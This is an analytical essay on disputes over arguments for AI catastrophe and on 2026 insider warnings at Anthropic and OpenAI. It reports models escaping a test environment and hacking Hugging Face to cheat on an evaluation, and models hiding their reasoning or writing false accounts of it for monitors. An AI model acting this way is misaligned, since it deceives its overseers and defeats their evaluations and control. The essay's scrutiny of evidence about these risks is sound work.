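Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, made their complaint about the lack of a standard argument three weeks after Dai's essay. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it came closest to one, but they found it hard to answer too. The chapter with its main argument contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no experimental research. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares neither stated their premises clearly nor offered a theory testable on present systems.

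Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of an AI's real motives, since developers train it to behave that way and many different motives could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answered that the same argument applies to anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. People have other evidence about their colleagues, though, including that almost none of them are poisoners, which weakens the comparison. No such record exists for a new kind of AI, and the two sides disagree about what to assume without one.

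When a member of the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the essay there, one reader agreed that the field has no standard text but didn't think this excused critics, who can read several texts and answer the best version of the argument, as academics normally do. The reader had discussed the book with friends, who each found flaws in it and then ways to repair them. Another reader replied that a repaired argument belongs to whoever repaired it. Yudkowsky and Soares might reject the repairs, so critics should answer what the two actually published, and the friends should publish their own version. This reply seems right, and it makes the same request for a written argument that recurs throughout the dispute.

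Mechanize's founders could have chosen better arguments to criticize. Carlsmith's six premises or Ngo's four claims would have met their complaint about unclear premises, though perhaps not the one about testing. But a critic who refutes Carlsmith will hear that Yudkowsky's case is different, and vice versa. This is the burden on critics that Van Nostrand described, multiplied across a whole field. A single agreed text would reduce that burden, but people who reach a similar conclusion for different reasons can't honestly sign one.

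A LessWrong user, S.K., tried to show that the book's argument is easy to condense by summarising most of its chapters in about a sentence each. The fourth chapter's summary is that an AI's goals match, at best, what its developers rewarded in training, not what they were trying to instil. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that makes the arguments look worse than they are. The summary makes the steps of the argument easier to find. It also lets a reader see how much depends on the next step, the claim that these goals won't happen to include human flourishing, which needs more support than one sentence can give.

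Later events didn't settle the argument about testing. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes how two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in 2026 and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed an AI's cheating on coding tasks as evidence that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues had called that sort of cheating one of the most plausible future risks because present systems already did it, and thought developers would fix such problems as they appeared. Both sides can therefore say the break-in fits their view. The incident would have been much more informative if each side had written down beforehand how often it expected such incidents and how serious they would be.

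### Writing for everyone

The book's many stories suggest another explanation for the missing arguments, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares focused on readers who wouldn't have wanted them. A critic of MIRI's style of explanation worried that people who write for a mass audience may train themselves to produce eloquent allegories and never write the plain explanation that would convince specialists, whose support they need if they want governments to stop AI development. The critic had nonetheless given copies of the book to two mathematics professors and donated $1,000 to MIRI.

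The critic was responding to someone else's essay, which used a similar picture. It compared trained AI systems to shapes that all pass the same test but look very different elsewhere, and concluded that because so many shapes would pass, developers shouldn't expect to get the one they wanted. The critic argued that training favours simple shapes rather than picking at random, so the real question is whether the simplest system that fits the training data is safe.

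Suppose 1,000 possible systems would pass the test, and 990 of them are dangerous. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of getting a dangerous one is 99%. If each of the ten safe systems is simpler, and therefore a thousand times as likely to emerge as each dangerous one, the chance falls to about 9%. If the simplest system is dangerous, the chance could be higher than 99%. The number of dangerous systems is the same in every case, so it doesn't determine the risk by itself. The critic thought the picture was a bad reason to believe alignment is hard, but didn't think alignment was easy.

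The essay's author replied that they still believed what they had written, with slightly less confidence, and wouldn't tell readers something false to lead them to a true conclusion. Someone who spoke for MIRI's approach said they had limited time, felt they had reached diminishing returns on refining their own views, and mostly wanted to scare policymakers and the public, because they thought both ought to be scared. They also doubted that an argument has to convince sceptical experts before it can influence a government. The critic asked whether they had read one of the standard undergraduate textbooks on the technology they were trying to ban.

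This is good evidence that writing for the public took time away from writing for experts for at least one person, who said so and defended the choice. It doesn't show the deeper harm that Nguyen calls guidance, in which people come to believe whatever is easiest to explain. Nor is it clear that experts would otherwise have got the arguments they wanted from Yudkowsky and Soares. A reader discussing Barnett and colleagues' essay mentioned that the philosopher Will MacAskill and Clara Collier had both found the book too close to earlier versions of the argument, given how much AI had changed over the previous decade. Yudkowsky had written those earlier versions, including *AGI Ruin*, for people who already followed the subject. If the same explanation is missing from both the book and the earlier versions, writing for a mass audience can't be the whole reason.

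### Warnings without names

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Hardly anyone could check this judgement. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning, or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

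Finding "more than two dozen" sources is little evidence of how common the worry is. If the two companies had 8,000 employees between them, a good reporter could find two dozen worried people whether 1% of the staff, or 80 people, were this worried or half of them were. Some of the sources didn't work at either company, and those who did could only give an impression of what their colleagues thought.

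The sources may not be independent either. Suppose hearing from one of them should double the odds that the models are unsafe. Hearing from 24 who had each reached that view from separate evidence would multiply the odds by nearly 17 million, but if all 24 had read the same internal test report, the odds would still only double. Insiders share offices, documents and worries, so the right multiplier is probably much closer to two, but readers can't calculate it without knowing what each person saw.

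An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim that the companies have much stronger models than they sell doesn't depend on an unnamed source. The claim about hidden reasoning has some support from named sources. In October, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist saying much the same in public. They had worked directly on the subject, and one of them had investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

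The claim that no one can safely release these models is a judgement about what the tests mean, and the report contains very little that would help readers assess it. The sources' fear that executives will put profit before safety is even harder to assess, because it concerns other people's motives.

A developer may keep a model off the market without being afraid of it. In August Anthropic published a report describing an unreleased "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding and other internal work. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains with no intention of releasing (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic said that month it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

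That report is the more legible document, since a critic can search it for weak safeguards. But its length doesn't prove its conclusion, in which the company had an obvious interest. The report came out three months before the anonymous warnings, which may concern newer models, so the two don't necessarily contradict each other. In reply to the warnings, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which concedes that a model can be dangerous before release.

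### Why insiders might not sign

The signatures on a milder statement suggest that the missing names aren't a sign of a weak case. *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,200 employees signed in July, said that AI's benefits weren't guaranteed and asked for the means to slow down if necessary. That is much milder than saying that present models are unsafe. Amodei himself signed it, and both companies came to endorse it, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Yet in a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. It is therefore no surprise that people making a harsher claim stay anonymous.

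The copy also shows that only 70 of the 1,134 signatories, or 6%, added a public comment. The rest may have had excellent reasons for signing, or may have signed because people they respected had. The statement is far better evidence of how many insiders share a view than a count of a reporter's sources, but readers learn almost nothing about why those insiders hold it.

Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that the company's handling of their dismissal had made people they used to work with afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the rules as they understood them. This is their own account, and they have a stake in the dispute. But employees could become more careful without knowing who was right, and if they do, outsiders will hear less from the people who see the test results first.

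Some insiders did speak under their own names. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he posted messages accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). In another Fortune (2026) story, a colleague, Marks, said that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems and that more senior employees were more worried. An anonymous survey of all staff could check the claim about seniority if it grouped answers by seniority and by whether people had seen the test results themselves. It would also supply the total that the Axios report lacks and show whether those who know most are more worried than those who have only heard about the results.

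Financial incentives could be a reason either to doubt the warnings or to trust them. Taylor had argued in 2019 that people gain from making AI seem close and powerful, and a company that calls its own models too strong to release is also advertising them. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and IBTimes UK noted that they fell below their original price on the morning Axios published. An employee who held shares and warned a reporter was speaking against their own interest, which is some reason to trust the warning. Readers don't know which sources held shares, so they can't take this into account.

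The companies' leaders published their own accounts six days later. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes a long essay in which Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He wanted the government to be able to halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, and developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limiting how far AI surpasses people. They wrote that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

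These essays make it harder to dismiss the unnamed employees as a disgruntled few, since the people running both companies now say in public that control is a serious problem. They are also some evidence against several employees' claim to Mills that executives have lost touch with the risks. But a leader can describe the danger well and still judge the risk worth taking, which is what the employees feared. The essays call for a power to halt dangerous models, but they are much less specific than the unnamed employees about whether any particular model is dangerous now.

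Both Amodei and the fired researchers want outside evaluators to work inside the companies. An evaluator could report how many tests a company had run, in how many the model had hidden its reasoning, and what the company did next, without exposing any employee or publishing details that would help a competitor. Readers would still have to trust someone, as they did when Open Philanthropy relied on an anonymous reviewer in 2017, but they would know who the evaluator was and could ask what the evaluator hadn't been allowed to see. Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. A month later, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to give evaluators less access.
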